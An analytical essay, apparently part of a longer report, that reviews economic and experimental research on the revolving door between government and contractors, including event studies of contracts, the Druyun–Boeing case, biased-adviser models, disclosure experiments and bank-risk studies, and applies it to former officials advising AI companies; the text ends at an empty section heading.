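To see what happens to contracts, Emery and Faccio arranged their data so that each row described one firm, one agency and one year, such as a particular software company and the Air Force in 2012. For each row they recorded whether the agency signed a contract with the firm. They then lined up the rows around the year of a hire and compared each year with the period three or more years before it, a method called an event study. Firms that hire officials differ in many ways from firms that don't, so they added three sets of controls, known as fixed effects:

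- **Firm-agency effects** remove anything permanent about the pair, such as headquarters in the same city. The study compares the software company's dealings with the Air Force only with its own dealings with the Air Force in other years.
- **Agency-industry-year effects** remove changes in what an agency buys from a whole industry. If the Air Force buys more software from everyone in 2012, the increase doesn't count as a gain from the hire.
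- **Firm-year effects** remove changes in all of a firm's government business at once. If the company releases a better product that every agency wants, or doubles its lobbying, that doesn't count either.

Only changes specific to one firm and one agency remain, and the table gives them in percentage points. On average, an agency had about a 2.7% chance of signing a contract with a given firm in a given year. An asterisk marks results that chance alone would rarely produce (the 5% level).

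| Year, counted from the hire | Official hired within two years of leaving the agency | Official hired later |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| One year before | +2.1* | +0.3 |
| Year of the hire | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| One year after | +2.2* | +0.1 |
| Two years after | +2.4* | −0.6 |
| Three or more years after | +2.0* | −0.8 |

The increases after a recent official arrives are 74.3% to 87.1% of that average, the figures Emery and Faccio emphasize. In absolute terms, a firm's yearly chance of a contract rises from roughly 3% to roughly 5%. Firms gained nothing from hiring people who had left office more than two years earlier, typically 14 years earlier.

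By the year before the hire, though, the firm was already 75.0% more likely to sign a contract with the agency, so most of the increase came before the official joined. Emery and Faccio also compared these firms with others in the same industry that had similar size, profitability and market value but had hired no recent official. In that comparison, the early rise shrank to 1.4 points and was no longer statistically significant, while the later increases reached 3.1 points. This makes it more plausible that the official made a difference.

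### Expertise or favors

Emery and Faccio count only favors already done as a quid pro quo, so the benefits should come before the hire. The early rise in contracts looks like exactly that, but they give several reasons for preferring the expertise hypothesis:

- The firm may have won a contract first and then hired someone to help carry it out.
- Presidential appointees, who had the most power to do favors, showed no clear rise in contracts before they moved. This was true even around elections, when many of them could expect to lose their jobs.
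- Tests on more corrupt states, and on firms that had misstated their accounts, gave no support to the quid pro quo hypothesis.
- The gains lasted for three years or more after the hire, which is too long for them to come only from favors done in office.

The test on presidential appointees could easily have missed a rise as large as the one in the full sample, because its margin of error was several times larger than that rise.

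A bigger difficulty is that Emery and Faccio count personal connections as knowledge, along with technical understanding. A former official who knows how to write a good bid fits their hypothesis, and so does one who phones an old colleague for help, though most people would call that a favor. The later hires don't separate these cases, because contacts lose their value over 14 years just as knowledge does. Contracts rose less in the year of the hire, when section 207(c) stops many senior officials from lobbying their old agencies, than in the years that followed. That might suggest contacts matter, but the differences are too small to prove it.

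Other benefits are just as ambiguous. Emery and Faccio cite Cen and colleagues (2023), who found that firms employing former officials received a disproportionate share of tariff exemptions. Those firms may have submitted better applications, or reviewers may have favored names they recognized. Overall, the evidence makes it unlikely that most hires are rewards for past favors. It doesn't settle whether firms gain more from their recruits' knowledge or connections, and Emery and Faccio call their main findings descriptive.

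### The government pays more

Even if companies hire former officials for their expertise, the public may lose money. Emery and Faccio examined about 10.6 million contracts and found that the price went up after signing in about 1.2% of them. The chance of an increase more than doubled if the firm had a recent former official of the contracting agency in a top position when it signed. Price increases were also 24.0% larger on these contracts.

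Emery and Faccio found the effect in fixed-price contracts, which agencies use for simpler purchases. This weakens one innocent explanation, that firms hire officials when they take on complicated work, which is hard to price in advance. If that were the reason, the effect should be strongest in cost-plus contracts, which agencies use for uncertain projects and under which the government covers the contractor's costs and adds a fee. Emery and Faccio had far fewer cost-plus contracts to study, so they can't rule out an effect there as well. Another possible explanation is that a former official knows which changes the agency will agree to pay for, which would help a firm that bids low and raises the price later.

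Emery and Faccio estimate the extra cost at $27.5 billion over the period. Firms without a recent official had price increases on 0.86% of contracts, averaging 188% of the original price, which adds about 1.6% to the cost of an average contract. Firms with a recent official had increases on 2.10% of contracts, averaging 238%, which adds about 5.0%. Emery and Faccio reached their estimate by multiplying the difference, 3.38 percentage points, by the $813 billion in contracts that firms with recent officials signed.

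This sum is based on the assumption that the hires caused the increases, and it may be too high even if they did. Price increases were a much smaller percentage on large contracts, which presumably account for most of the money. Some increases may also have paid for extra work.

### Military contractors after September 11

A sudden rise in spending makes it easier to see what connections are worth, because firms can't have recruited directors in anticipation of it. After the attacks of September 2001 and the start of the war in Afghanistan, Pentagon purchases rose from $170 billion in fiscal year 2002 to $212 billion the next year. In *The Lion's Share*, Ağca and Igan (2023) compared how firms with and without political connections fared. They counted a board as connected if one of its directors had worked in the armed forces, or had served on another board with someone who had.

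In a 2015 draft, Ağca and Igan reported that defense contracts grew by 93% at firms with connected boards and by 5% at the rest. Fewer than 1% of the firms had such boards, so the 93% figure rests on a small group. It may also be too high, because the estimate for firms that lobbied fell from 92% in the draft to around one third in the published version. Ağca and Igan also concluded in the draft that connections had caused the larger contracts, but in *The Lion's Share* (2022), a working-paper version, they no longer believed their data could identify a causal link.

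Among firms with connected boards, the gains went mainly to those with limited ability to support the war effort efficiently, and came mainly when contracts received less scrutiny. That pattern is hard to explain by expertise, in the sense of being good at the work, or by connected firms happening to make what the Pentagon suddenly needed. According to the 2022 version, connections may also have helped by passing on useful information. If the result carries over to AI, connections would matter most when the military buys in a hurry and few people check the contracts.

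Connections may also help firms win contracts when government budgets are tight. In *Doing More for Less?*, Ağca, Igan and colleagues (2025) found that firms that increased their lobbying won more contracts after sequestration, a round of automatic federal budget cuts. But they studied lobbying, not the hiring of former officials, and could not rule out that lobbyists gave agencies information they needed.

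### Directors' connections and contractors' profits

Having former officials on the board does not appear to bring contractors easy money. In *Political Connections of the Boards of Directors*, Wang (2014) studied 96 large Pentagon contractors from 2007 to 2009. He compared each contractor's return on assets (profit as a share of everything a company owns) with that of a firm of similar size in the same industry that was not on his list of major contractors. Contractors with no former officials on the board beat their counterparts by 4 percentage points, while those with at least one beat them by only 1 point.

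Wang's explanation is that directors with government experience know how far a contractor can push before auditors or prosecutors intervene, and they restrain the company. If this is right, a former Pentagon official might also make an AI company more cautious, for example by warning managers about a contract that looks profitable but could lead to an investigation. But Wang inferred this restraint from profits and did not observe any director raising an objection.

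Wang's comparison also depends on only 19 companies, out of 96, that had no connected director. He counted almost any past federal or military job as a connection. The connected companies were about three times as large by assets, though Wang allowed for size and still found lower profits. Low profits don't necessarily mean that the government got a good deal. A contractor whose costs are rising can charge the government more without earning more, so Wang's finding is compatible with Emery and Faccio's price increases.

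Three naval officers, Brewen, Couchman and Harvey (2020), later repeated the analysis for 2009 to 2018 in *Do Corporate Officers' Political Connections affect Dod Contractor Profitability?*, a master's thesis that Wang helped supervise. They did not find the same restraint. Contractors were 0.9 percentage points more profitable than comparable firms, and political connections explained little of the difference. Companies whose boards had a larger share of "political heavyweights", such as former members of Congress and three- or four-star officers, may have been slightly more profitable.

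Their measures were rough. They compared Lockheed Martin with Volvo because both make transportation equipment, and they counted a seat on the Boy Scouts' board as a lesser form of political influence. Still, Wang's result looks too fragile to show that former officials generally restrain their employers.

### The Druyun case

Some hires are corrupt. Darleen Druyun was the Air Force's top career procurement official from 1993 to 2002. While she was negotiating with Boeing over the lease of 100 tanker aircraft, she was also negotiating a job there, and she agreed to a higher price for the planes, according to court records cited in Jablonski's *Former Air Force official gets nine months in prison*. She also gave Boeing information about the bidding. Federal News Network reported that she called all this a "parting gift" and admitted favoring the company on three other occasions, including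 a $4 billion contract to modernize C-130 transport planes. Air Force Magazine's *Washington Watch* (2004) reported that she also wanted jobs at Boeing for her daughter and son-in-law.

Boeing hired Druyun and fired her ten months later. In April 2004 she pleaded guilty to conspiring to break the conflict-of-interest law, but insisted her offense was a technicality. HeraldNet's *Tanker figure sentenced* reported that she then failed a lie-detector test, conceded that Boeing had benefited and admitted altering her journals to support her story. A judge sentenced her to nine months in prison.

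Michael Sears, Boeing's chief financial officer, had continued the job talks knowing they created a conflict of interest. He received four months in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the Department of Justice (2005). The tanker deal did not go ahead. The Department of Justice announced that Boeing had agreed in 2006 to pay $565 million to settle civil claims over Druyun and a separate matter involving rocket launches.

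Her case is unusual because she had great personal power over what the Air Force paid, held it for nearly a decade and repeatedly used it to benefit a company that was always bidding for contracts. She also discussed a job with Boeing while setting the terms of its contract, which was already illegal. Most of the former officials at AI companies never had that kind of control. For example, a senator can vote for a defense budget but doesn't negotiate the price of a software license.

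The case is still a reason to be cautious about Emery and Faccio's conclusion. Druyun was a career official, so a test limited to presidential appointees would presumably have left her out. Investigators also learned the extent of her favors to Boeing only after she failed the lie-detector test, so the small number of convictions is weak evidence that such favors are rare. But she did the damage while she was still at the Air Force, and the published accounts of the case don't suggest that she changed what Boeing was willing to build or sell.

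### The selection effect

Companies hire former officials for innocent reasons far more often than for improper ones. For example, a company may have already decided to seek military work and hire a former official for that reason. If its military sales then grow, the hire appears to have caused the growth.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each sell the Army $2 million of their image-recognition software a year. In January 2024 Alder's board decides to pursue military work. The company drops an internal rule against military uses, recruits engineers with security clearances and builds a version of its product for classified networks. In June it hires a retired general. In September it announces that it has dropped the rule, and by 2026 its yearly sales to the Army are $20 million.

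Alder dropped the rule five months before the general arrived, so he had nothing to do with that decision. A before-and-after comparison would still attribute $18 million in extra sales to him, and probably the end of the rule too. Suppose that Birch made the same decision in the same month, hired no general and reached $17 million in sales. Then only about $3 million of Alder's sales could be attributed to the general, and even this may come from some other difference between the companies.

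Emery and Faccio's controls would not fully solve this problem. They would remove a general increase in the Army's purchases from software companies, and any growth in Alder's sales to all agencies. But the fixed effects would not remove a change like Alder's decision, which concerns one company and one agency from a particular date. The rise in contracts before officials arrive suggests that this often happens. Emery and Faccio similarly conclude that firms tend to appoint an agency's former officials when they expect to do more business with it.

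Emery and Faccio found no clear drop in contracts after officials left, which also fits this explanation. If the contracts depended on the official, they should have fallen. The official may have taught colleagues enough for the company to manage alone, or the company may have been able to win the contracts anyway.

Simpler studies are more exposed to the same problem. Wasson and Quinn (2023), in *Bringing home the bacon*, found that large American companies with former officials on their boards won more government contracts between 2017 and 2020, and concluded that the revolving door "is paying off for companies". *Political Connections and Government Contracting* (2024) reports that connected firms in many countries win more and larger contracts. We would expect both results if connections help, but also if companies that depend on government recruit people who understand it. Either explanation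 could also account for the gap in Wang's sample, where contractors with connected boards earned 22% of their revenue from the Pentagon, compared with 9% for the others.

The selection effect is a particular problem when judging AI companies' red lines. A company may drop a restriction and hire a general as parts of the same plan, and outsiders usually see only when it announces each one. Minutes showing when the board decided, and who had argued for the decision, would be much better evidence than the order of the announcements.

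### What access is worth when the other party governs

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) measures the value of access by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. Their revenue fell by 24% when that senator left office. The drop was immediate, did not reverse quickly, and was larger for more senior senators.

The lobbyists understood Congress just as well the day after the senator left, so the drop is good evidence that clients had been paying for access. Some of the remaining 76% may also have been payment for access, since many lobbyists know more than one politician. Connections probably make up a smaller share of the value of someone who runs a compliance department or advises engineers, because lobbyists sell access for a living.

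A company's contracts can also depend on which party holds power. In the 1994 elections, Republicans took control of both the House and the Senate. *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) found that companies with directors connected to the winning party then received significantly more in government contracts, while companies connected to the losing party received less. The election did not change what the directors knew, so expertise alone can't explain the shift in contracts. The selection effect is also a less likely explanation, because the companies had chosen most of these directors before they knew who would win.

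These findings suggest that AI companies have not hired former Biden officials mainly for immediate access to the government. Many of these officials were at OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026, well into a Trump administration in which few of them probably had close contacts. The companies may have wanted their knowledge, or found them easy to recruit after they lost their jobs. The companies may also have expected the officials' contacts to become useful again under the next president.

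A company can protect itself by recruiting from both parties. Anthropic's advisory council includes Roy Blunt, a Republican, and Jon Tester, a Democrat, so at least one of its former senators should have friends in the majority after any election. But party is only a rough guide to access. Driscoll served in the current administration, but after his clash with Hegseth, the Pentagon may not especially welcome his calls even once the law allows him to make them.

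## How an adviser changes a company's decision

Contract records show what a company sold, but not why its managers agreed to sell it. A former official could influence that decision by telling managers something they didn't know, or by recommending what serves the official's own interests. Managers might also adopt the official's views because they admire former officials or feel they belong to the same group. Or they may have already decided, and want a respected person to endorse the decision.

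Outsiders rarely see the advice that AI companies receive, so the evidence comes from economic models, laboratory experiments and research on bank regulation. This evidence helps show what each kind of influence would look like, but not how common each one is at AI companies.

### New information

Suppose a company is deciding whether a military customer may use its model to summarize drone footage. Its managers assume that an analyst will check every summary against the video. A former intelligence officer tells them that analysts on a night shift would have no time to do this, so the managers limit the tool to footage that isn't urgent.

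If an adviser changed the decision by providing information, the company's written risk assessment should afterward contain a specific new fact that other people can check. Managers should also react in much the same way if a junior engineer brings them that fact. Over many decisions, the advice should sometimes lead the company to permit more and sometimes less, because there is no reason for new facts always to favor one side.

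Good information doesn't always change a decision, even when it comes from a famous expert. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) gives an example from 2005, two years before the financial crisis began. Raghuram Rajan, a leading finance scholar, argued at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalization was making the world's financial system less stable. The Fed's vice chair and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticized him, and the Fed didn't change its policy.

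### Biased recommendations

An adviser may know the facts and still have a reason to slant them. A retired general may want soldiers to have a tool he wishes he'd had, or he may own shares in a contractor that would use it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from a biased adviser who can't prove what he says.

Suppose the safe scope of a deployment is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, where 0 means permitting none of the proposed uses and 1 means permitting all of them. The adviser knows the safe scope and the company doesn't. The company wants to permit exactly that scope, but the adviser wants it to permit 0.1 more, and the company knows this. Each one's loss grows with the square of the difference between the scope it wants and the scope the company permits.

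The adviser can't credibly report the exact number. If the company believed him, he would report 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. The company would expect this and subtract 0.1, so he would add 0.2, and soon the company could learn nothing from his numbers.

A vaguer report can still be credible. Suppose the adviser reports only whether the safe scope is below or above some cutoff x. The company then permits the middle of the range he names, which is x/2 or (1 + x)/2. He will report honestly only if he is indifferent between these two outcomes when the safe scope is exactly x. The scope he wants, x plus his bias b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

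x + b = (1 + 2x)/4, so x = 1/2 − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The company permits 0.15 if the adviser reports "below 0.3" and 0.65 if he reports "above 0.3". If the safe scope is 0.2, the adviser wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he truthfully reports "below 0.3". If the safe scope is 0.35, he truthfully reports "above 0.3", and the company permits 0.65, nearly twice what is safe. The advice still helps, because the company misses the safe scope by 0.145 on average, compared with 0.25 if it had no adviser and always permitted 0.5.

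This is the most informative equilibrium, meaning the company learns as much as it can when neither side could do better by behaving differently. The adviser can make N different credible reports only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. A bias of 0.05 allows three reports and a bias of 0.01 allows seven. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the cutoff falls to zero and the adviser can't credibly convey anything. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the result.

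If an adviser to an AI company were biased, their recommendations would lean the same way in case after case. An expert with the same facts and no stake in the answer would usually recommend something more restrictive (or less restrictive, if the adviser is overcautious). Managers who understood the bias would rely on the adviser for broad verdicts, such as "fine for logistics but not for targeting", and go to others for details.

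### When the company shares the bias

The example assumes that the company wants exactly the safe scope. A real company may want more, because it earns money from every extra use while other people suffer most of the harm. Suppose that, like the adviser, it wants 0.1 more than is safe. The adviser then has no reason to mislead it, so he reports the exact number. The company permits 0.1 more than he reports, or everything if the safe scope is above 0.9.

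This company learns far more from its adviser, but it exceeds the safe scope by almost 0.1 on average, and outsiders bear the consequences. The company that wanted only the safe scope exceeds it by about 0.07 on average and is too cautious just as often. Good communication between an AI company and a former official is therefore weak evidence that the company's decisions are safe, since the two may understand each other well because they want the same thing.

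Outsiders aren't always worse off when the company is better informed. A company that gets only vague reports sometimes exceeds the safe scope by as much as 0.35, while the better-informed one never exceeds it by more than 0.1. If damage grows much faster than the excess, as it might with a system that helps choose military targets, outsiders could prefer a steady small excess to an occasional large one. The model can't be used to determine which is better for them without an estimate of how the harm grows.

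A second adviser can help if the two want different things. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied a decision-maker who consults two perfectly informed experts in turn. They found that consulting the second adds nothing if both are biased in the same direction, but consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. Even then, the decision-maker doesn't learn everything unless the experts can also rebut each other.

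This is one argument for a mixed advisory board. But a board can look mixed without its members having opposite biases. A Republican senator and a Democratic one may both want the military to use more AI, and then the second has little to add on that question. The model also assumes that each expert knows the whole truth. If one knows about intelligence work and the other about model testing, the company could learn from both even if they lean the same way.

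### Disclosing an adviser's conflict

These models assume that the company knows how biased its adviser is, but real managers may not. Requiring advisers to tell the company about their conflicts of interest could help, but experiments suggest that it can also make the advice worse.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which students estimated how much money was in jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The 147 participants were either advisers, who could examine each jar closely, or estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. All estimators earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators whose advisers were paid for high guesses saw a bold note about the adviser's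 pay directly under the advice.

The jars held $18.16 on average. The results were:

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

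Disclosure roughly doubled the amount by which advisers with a conflict exaggerated. Estimators trusted the advice less, but not by enough to offset the added exaggeration. The advice rose by $4, while the gap between the advice and their guesses widened by less than $2.50. Their average guess with disclosure happened to be almost exactly right, but individual guesses varied so much that the typical error was larger than without disclosure.

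Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advice got worse. Advisers who expect people to discount what they say may exaggerate to make up for it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect known as moral licensing. A former official who tells an AI company's board that he owns shares in a drone maker may feel he has done his duty and then argue harder for the drone contract.

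Participants in the coin experiment generally underestimated how much was in the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth by accident. Cain therefore describes a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses, a task at which they were more accurate. Advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The four houses sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with an incentive to push estimates up suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it, while those paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 with or without disclosure.

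Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments showing that people could trust advice less after a disclosure and yet feel more pressure to follow it, because they now knew what the adviser stood to gain. *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), by the same researchers, found that people also worried that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation. This seems likely to matter in a boardroom, where a manager who rejects a general's advice just after he declares his shares can seem to be calling him dishonest.

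### When advisers can avoid the conflict

The advisers in the coin and house experiments could not turn down the pay that gave them a conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, showed that disclosure works much better when advisers can refuse such pay. Their advisers knew how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled in. Advisees could see only nine of the dots and earned money for an accurate estimate of the number filled in.

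In the first experiment, all advisers earned more if the advisee guessed too high. Disclosure again made the advice worse, from an average of 29 dots too high to 92. In the second, advisers could choose to be paid only when the advisee was accurate. Without disclosure, 63% of advisers accepted the conflict of interest, compared with 33% when they knew they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, the average advice fell from 62 dots too high to 8, and the share of advisees who got the answer right rose from 14% to 35%.

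A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, gave similar results. The share who accepted the conflict was 39% without disclosure, 16% with mandatory disclosure and 24% when advisers could decide whether to disclose. All those who refused the conflict chose to tell their advisees that they had. But Sah and Loewenstein told advisees whenever an adviser kept quiet. Voluntary disclosure may work less well in a company, where a busy manager might not notice that an adviser has declared nothing.

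Former officials can avoid some conflicts by selling their shares in contractors, refusing stock in the AI company or leaving another company's board. The experiments suggest that having to disclose these interests would lead some of them to do so. But an official can't undo a 30-year Army career, and loyalty to old colleagues may bias advice as much as shares do. The coin experiment is probably the better guide to that kind of conflict.

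The right policy also depends on what advisers think their job requires. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias when people thought the norm was to put clients first, and increase it when they thought the norm was to look after themselves. An AI company that wants honest advice should therefore tell its advisers whose interests to protect. If it asks them mainly to find new business, disclosing a stake in that business may not restrain them.

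Researchers disagree about how well disclosure works. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments in which disclosure worked often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Former officials who recommend a military contract probably believe what they say, which makes their bias harder to notice and correct. All these experiments involved small sums, and most paired strangers for a short time. An AI company may work with an adviser for years and find out how good the advice was.

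But experience helps only if the company wants accurate advice. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy's study of advisers with reputations to protect, suggests that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. However, an AI company that shares its adviser's bias has little reason to replace him with a more cautious one, so competition could reward the adviser who approves the most.

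### Identity and status

Managers may also agree with an adviser because of who the adviser is. Kwak calls a related process "cultural capture". He argued that banks could win over financial regulators before the crisis without bribes or job offers, because people more readily accept ideas from those they see as part of their own group, higher in status, or part of their social circle.

Kwak supports each part of this with research from outside finance. Swiss military trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although they had been assigned to platoons at random. In another experiment, researchers gave some participants a "star", supposedly for doing well on a trivia quiz but really almost at random, and other people then offered them more money. Kwak also cites a culture in which people listen more to great turtle hunters on public matters unrelated to hunting. An AI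 company could make the same mistake if it trusted a retired general's estimate of how likely a language model is to invent facts.

Personal contact influences people even when little money is involved. Kwak quotes a blogger who attended a Treasury meeting where the only material benefit was cookies. The blogger left with more sympathy for the officials and concluded, "I have been corrupted, a little."

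The influence between a former official and an AI company could go in either direction. Engineers may be flattered by a former CIA official's interest in their work and come to see the agency's needs as their own. Or the official may start to think like the company and tell it that the government would accept risks he would have rejected in his old job.

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most when the two sides resemble each other and have many social ties, when the industry has high status and an appealing social purpose, and when the issues are technically complex. AI companies that work on national security seem to fit most of this description. Complexity may be the most important factor, since managers who can't judge whether a deployment is safe have to decide whether to trust the person who tells them it is.

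If identity or status influenced managers, they would accept claims from a former official that they would question from anyone else, including claims outside the official's expertise. A company could test this by giving some managers a memo with the official's name on it and others the same memo without the name. The effect is almost impossible to detect from outside the company. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that it is hard to identify because regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and there is little data on social ties. For example, many regulators may simply have found the case for free financial markets convincing.

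Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, tried to measure identification directly, using survey answers from 254 supervisors at the two Dutch agencies that oversee the financial sector. The supervisors rated their agreement with statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". Those who had worked longer in finance identified somewhat more with the sector. Those who identified more with the sector rated their own work slightly lower, but only if they didn't also identify strongly with being a supervisor.

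The second finding is fragile. Identification with finance had almost no simple correlation with performance (−0.05), and the link became clear only when Veltrop and de Haan controlled for other answers, including how strongly supervisors identified with their profession. They also asked supervisors to guess how their boss would rate them, and these guesses matched the formal evaluations only weakly. They did not measure whether any supervisor was lenient toward a bank. At least one study of banks also attributes its result to supervisor bias, but it too had to infer the bias.

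The survey concerns people who moved from industry to government, whereas a general who joins an AI company moves the other way, but people who move in either direction may keep some loyalty to a former employer. Supervisors who had been in the job longer identified no less with finance than newer ones. Veltrop and de Haan therefore doubt that cooling-off periods would help, whereas Kwak thinks longer ones might weaken these loyalties. If the loyalties do last, a former Pentagon official may still see a deployment from the Pentagon's point of view after several years at an AI company. A strong sense of professional duty may limit the effect, but advising AI companies is not an established profession that people can identify with.

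### Cover for a decision already made

An adviser can also be useful to managers who don't intend to change their minds. Alder, the imaginary company that hired a general five months after dropping its rule against military uses, could still ask him to review the new policy. His approval would reassure employees who objected and give the board a reason not to examine the policy closely.

Managers may not realize they are using an adviser in this way. Kwak cites the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people adjust their beliefs to fit what they do. A regulator who sides with banks will feel better if she believes that free markets are good for ordinary people. Similarly, managers who have accepted a large defense contract will want to believe it is safe, and a former official who agrees makes that easier to believe.

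If a company wanted advice only to protect itself from criticism, it would seek it only after its managers had made promises to the customer. It would choose advisers whose views it already knew and ask them how, rather than whether, to carry out the plan. If an adviser objected, the company would consult someone else. It would also publicize an adviser's support more readily than the questions it had asked.

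Nakasone joined OpenAI, and Anthropic formed its advisory council, after each company had begun to allow national security work, so the advisers could have lent respectability to choices already made. But the dates are only weak evidence of this, because companies that wanted expertise might have hired in the same order. If a company turned down a contract because its advisers objected, that would be much stronger evidence that it wanted their advice as well as their reputations.

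## Effects on risk assessment: evidence from banks and other boards

AI companies don't regularly publish a measure of how much risk they take, but outsiders can estimate a bank's risk from its debts, bad loans and share price. Researchers have used these estimates to study whether banks become more cautious when someone with government experience joins them. Two detailed studies of American firms in the years around the 2008 financial crisis seem to disagree. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster) found that financial firms became safer after hiring former regulators. *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, 2016) found that banks with ties to regulators left the public bearing more of their risk.

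### Firms that hired former regulators

Shive and Forster studied executives and directors who had worked for the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, which also supervises banks) or one of five other financial regulators. According to Emery and Faccio, the study covered 994 publicly traded firms, 31% of which had at least one such executive or director.

In the quarter after a firm hired a former regulator, the swings in its share price that were not due to the wider market shrank by about 7.5% of their average size. If these swings had averaged 2% a day, for example, they would shrink to about 1.85%. Leverage, the share of a firm's assets funded with borrowed money, also fell. Firms cut their dividends, which left them more money to absorb losses. Firms where former regulators worked were also more likely to have a senior executive in charge of risk and a board committee to oversee it.

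Shive and Forster found no such changes when firms hired executives without regulatory experience, or former regulators whose agency did not regulate the firm. Most of the changes were larger when the recruit came from an agency that monitors how much risk firms take, such as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), than when the recruit came from one that mainly polices markets, such as the SEC.

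These comparisons make it unlikely that just any new executive would have had the same effect, but they don't show that the former regulators caused the change. Shive and Forster think firms hire these people when they see a need to reduce risk, perhaps because a regulator has told them to. That would be a selection effect, since the firm would have decided to become safer before the former regulator arrived.

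One of their tests supports this reading. Bankers sometimes gain regulatory experience without changing jobs, because banks elect some of the directors of their regional Federal Reserve Bank. When a firm's chief executive won one of these seats, the firm's risk did not fall. Experience may make a firm safer only if the firm sought it, or a part-time board seat may teach much less about risk than a career spent examining banks.

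Shive and Forster also looked for signs of favors. Regulators took about as many public actions against the firms in the two years after a hire as in the two years before, and imposed similar fines. Since regulators settle many matters privately, Shive and Forster concluded only that any quid pro quo was "not flagrant".

### How a bank can shift risk to the public

Lim and colleagues asked who pays when a bank's risk-taking leads to losses. The FDIC insures deposits, so it covers part of the loss if a bank fails, and taxpayers back the FDIC. Shareholders keep the profits if risky loans succeed but don't bear all the losses if the loans fail, which gives them a reason to take more risk. Supervisors try to remove that incentive by requiring a bank to rely less on debt and more on shareholders' money as its assets become riskier.

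Suppose two banks, Maple and Cedar, each have $100 million in assets. Each owes depositors $90 million, and the remaining $10 million belongs to shareholders. Both replace their safe loans with risky ones that are equally likely to be worth $120 million or $80 million a year later. The average is still $100 million. This example ignores interest and deposit insurance premiums.

Maple's supervisor makes its shareholders put in another $10 million, which the bank uses to repay depositors. It now owes $80 million, so it can repay everyone even if the loans do badly. The shareholders have $20 million at stake and will end up with either $40 million or nothing. On average they break even, and the insurer pays nothing.

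One of Cedar's ten directors also sits on its supervisor's advisory council, and the supervisor asks the shareholders for only $4 million. Cedar now owes $86 million. If the loans do badly, the insurer must pay the missing $6 million, so its expected cost is $3 million. The shareholders have $14 million at stake and are equally likely to end up with $34 million or nothing, an average of $17 million. Their expected gain of $3 million comes entirely from the insurer.

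Cedar's leverage fell from 90% to 86%, which was not enough to make up for its riskier loans. Someone who looked only at its debts would wrongly think it had become more careful.

### The two equations

Lim and colleagues looked for this pattern at 448 banks from 2001 to 2013, using two equations:

Δ(B/V) = α₀ + α₁Δσ + α₂(Δσ × C) + α₃C + controls + error

ΔIPP = β₀ + β₁Δσ + β₂(Δσ × C) + β₃C + controls + error

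Δ means the change from one year to the next. B is what the bank owes and V is the market value of its assets, so B/V is its leverage. σ is the volatility of those assets, which measures their risk. IPP is the premium per dollar of the bank's debt that the insurer would have to charge to break even. C is the share of the bank's directors with a connection to a regulator.

If supervision works, a bank reduces its leverage when its assets become riskier, so α₁ is negative. Leverage must also fall enough that the bank gains nothing from the extra risk, so β₁ is zero or negative. A positive α₂ means that connected banks reduce their leverage less than other banks for the same rise in risk. A positive β₂ means that they gain more from the insurance.

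In the example, volatility rises by 20 percentage points at both banks. Maple's leverage falls by 10 points, so α₁ is −10/20, or −0.5. Cedar's falls by only 4 points, a change of −0.2 for each point of volatility. Since C is 0.1 at Cedar, α₂ must be 3. The fair premium stays at zero for Maple, so β₁ is zero. For Cedar it rises to about 3.5% of its debt ($3 million out of $86 million), so β₂ is about 1.7.

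The actual estimates were 2.1 for α₂ and 1.1 for β₂. For a board of twelve, about the average size, they imply that a one-percentage-point rise in volatility increased the value of the insurance by 26 cents per $100 of debt at a bank with no connected directors and by 35 cents at a bank with one. Leverage barely fell at banks with no connected directors and rose slightly at banks with one.

Most of the subsidy in these averages comes from a minority of banks in poor condition. In at least half of the yearly observations, the insurance was worth less than a thousandth of 1% of the bank's debt. No one can observe the market value of a bank's loans directly, so Lim and colleagues estimated both V and σ from the bank's share price. This is a weakness because when a bank's shares crash, its leverage and volatility both appear to jump, even if its managers made no new decisions that year.

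### Who the connected directors were

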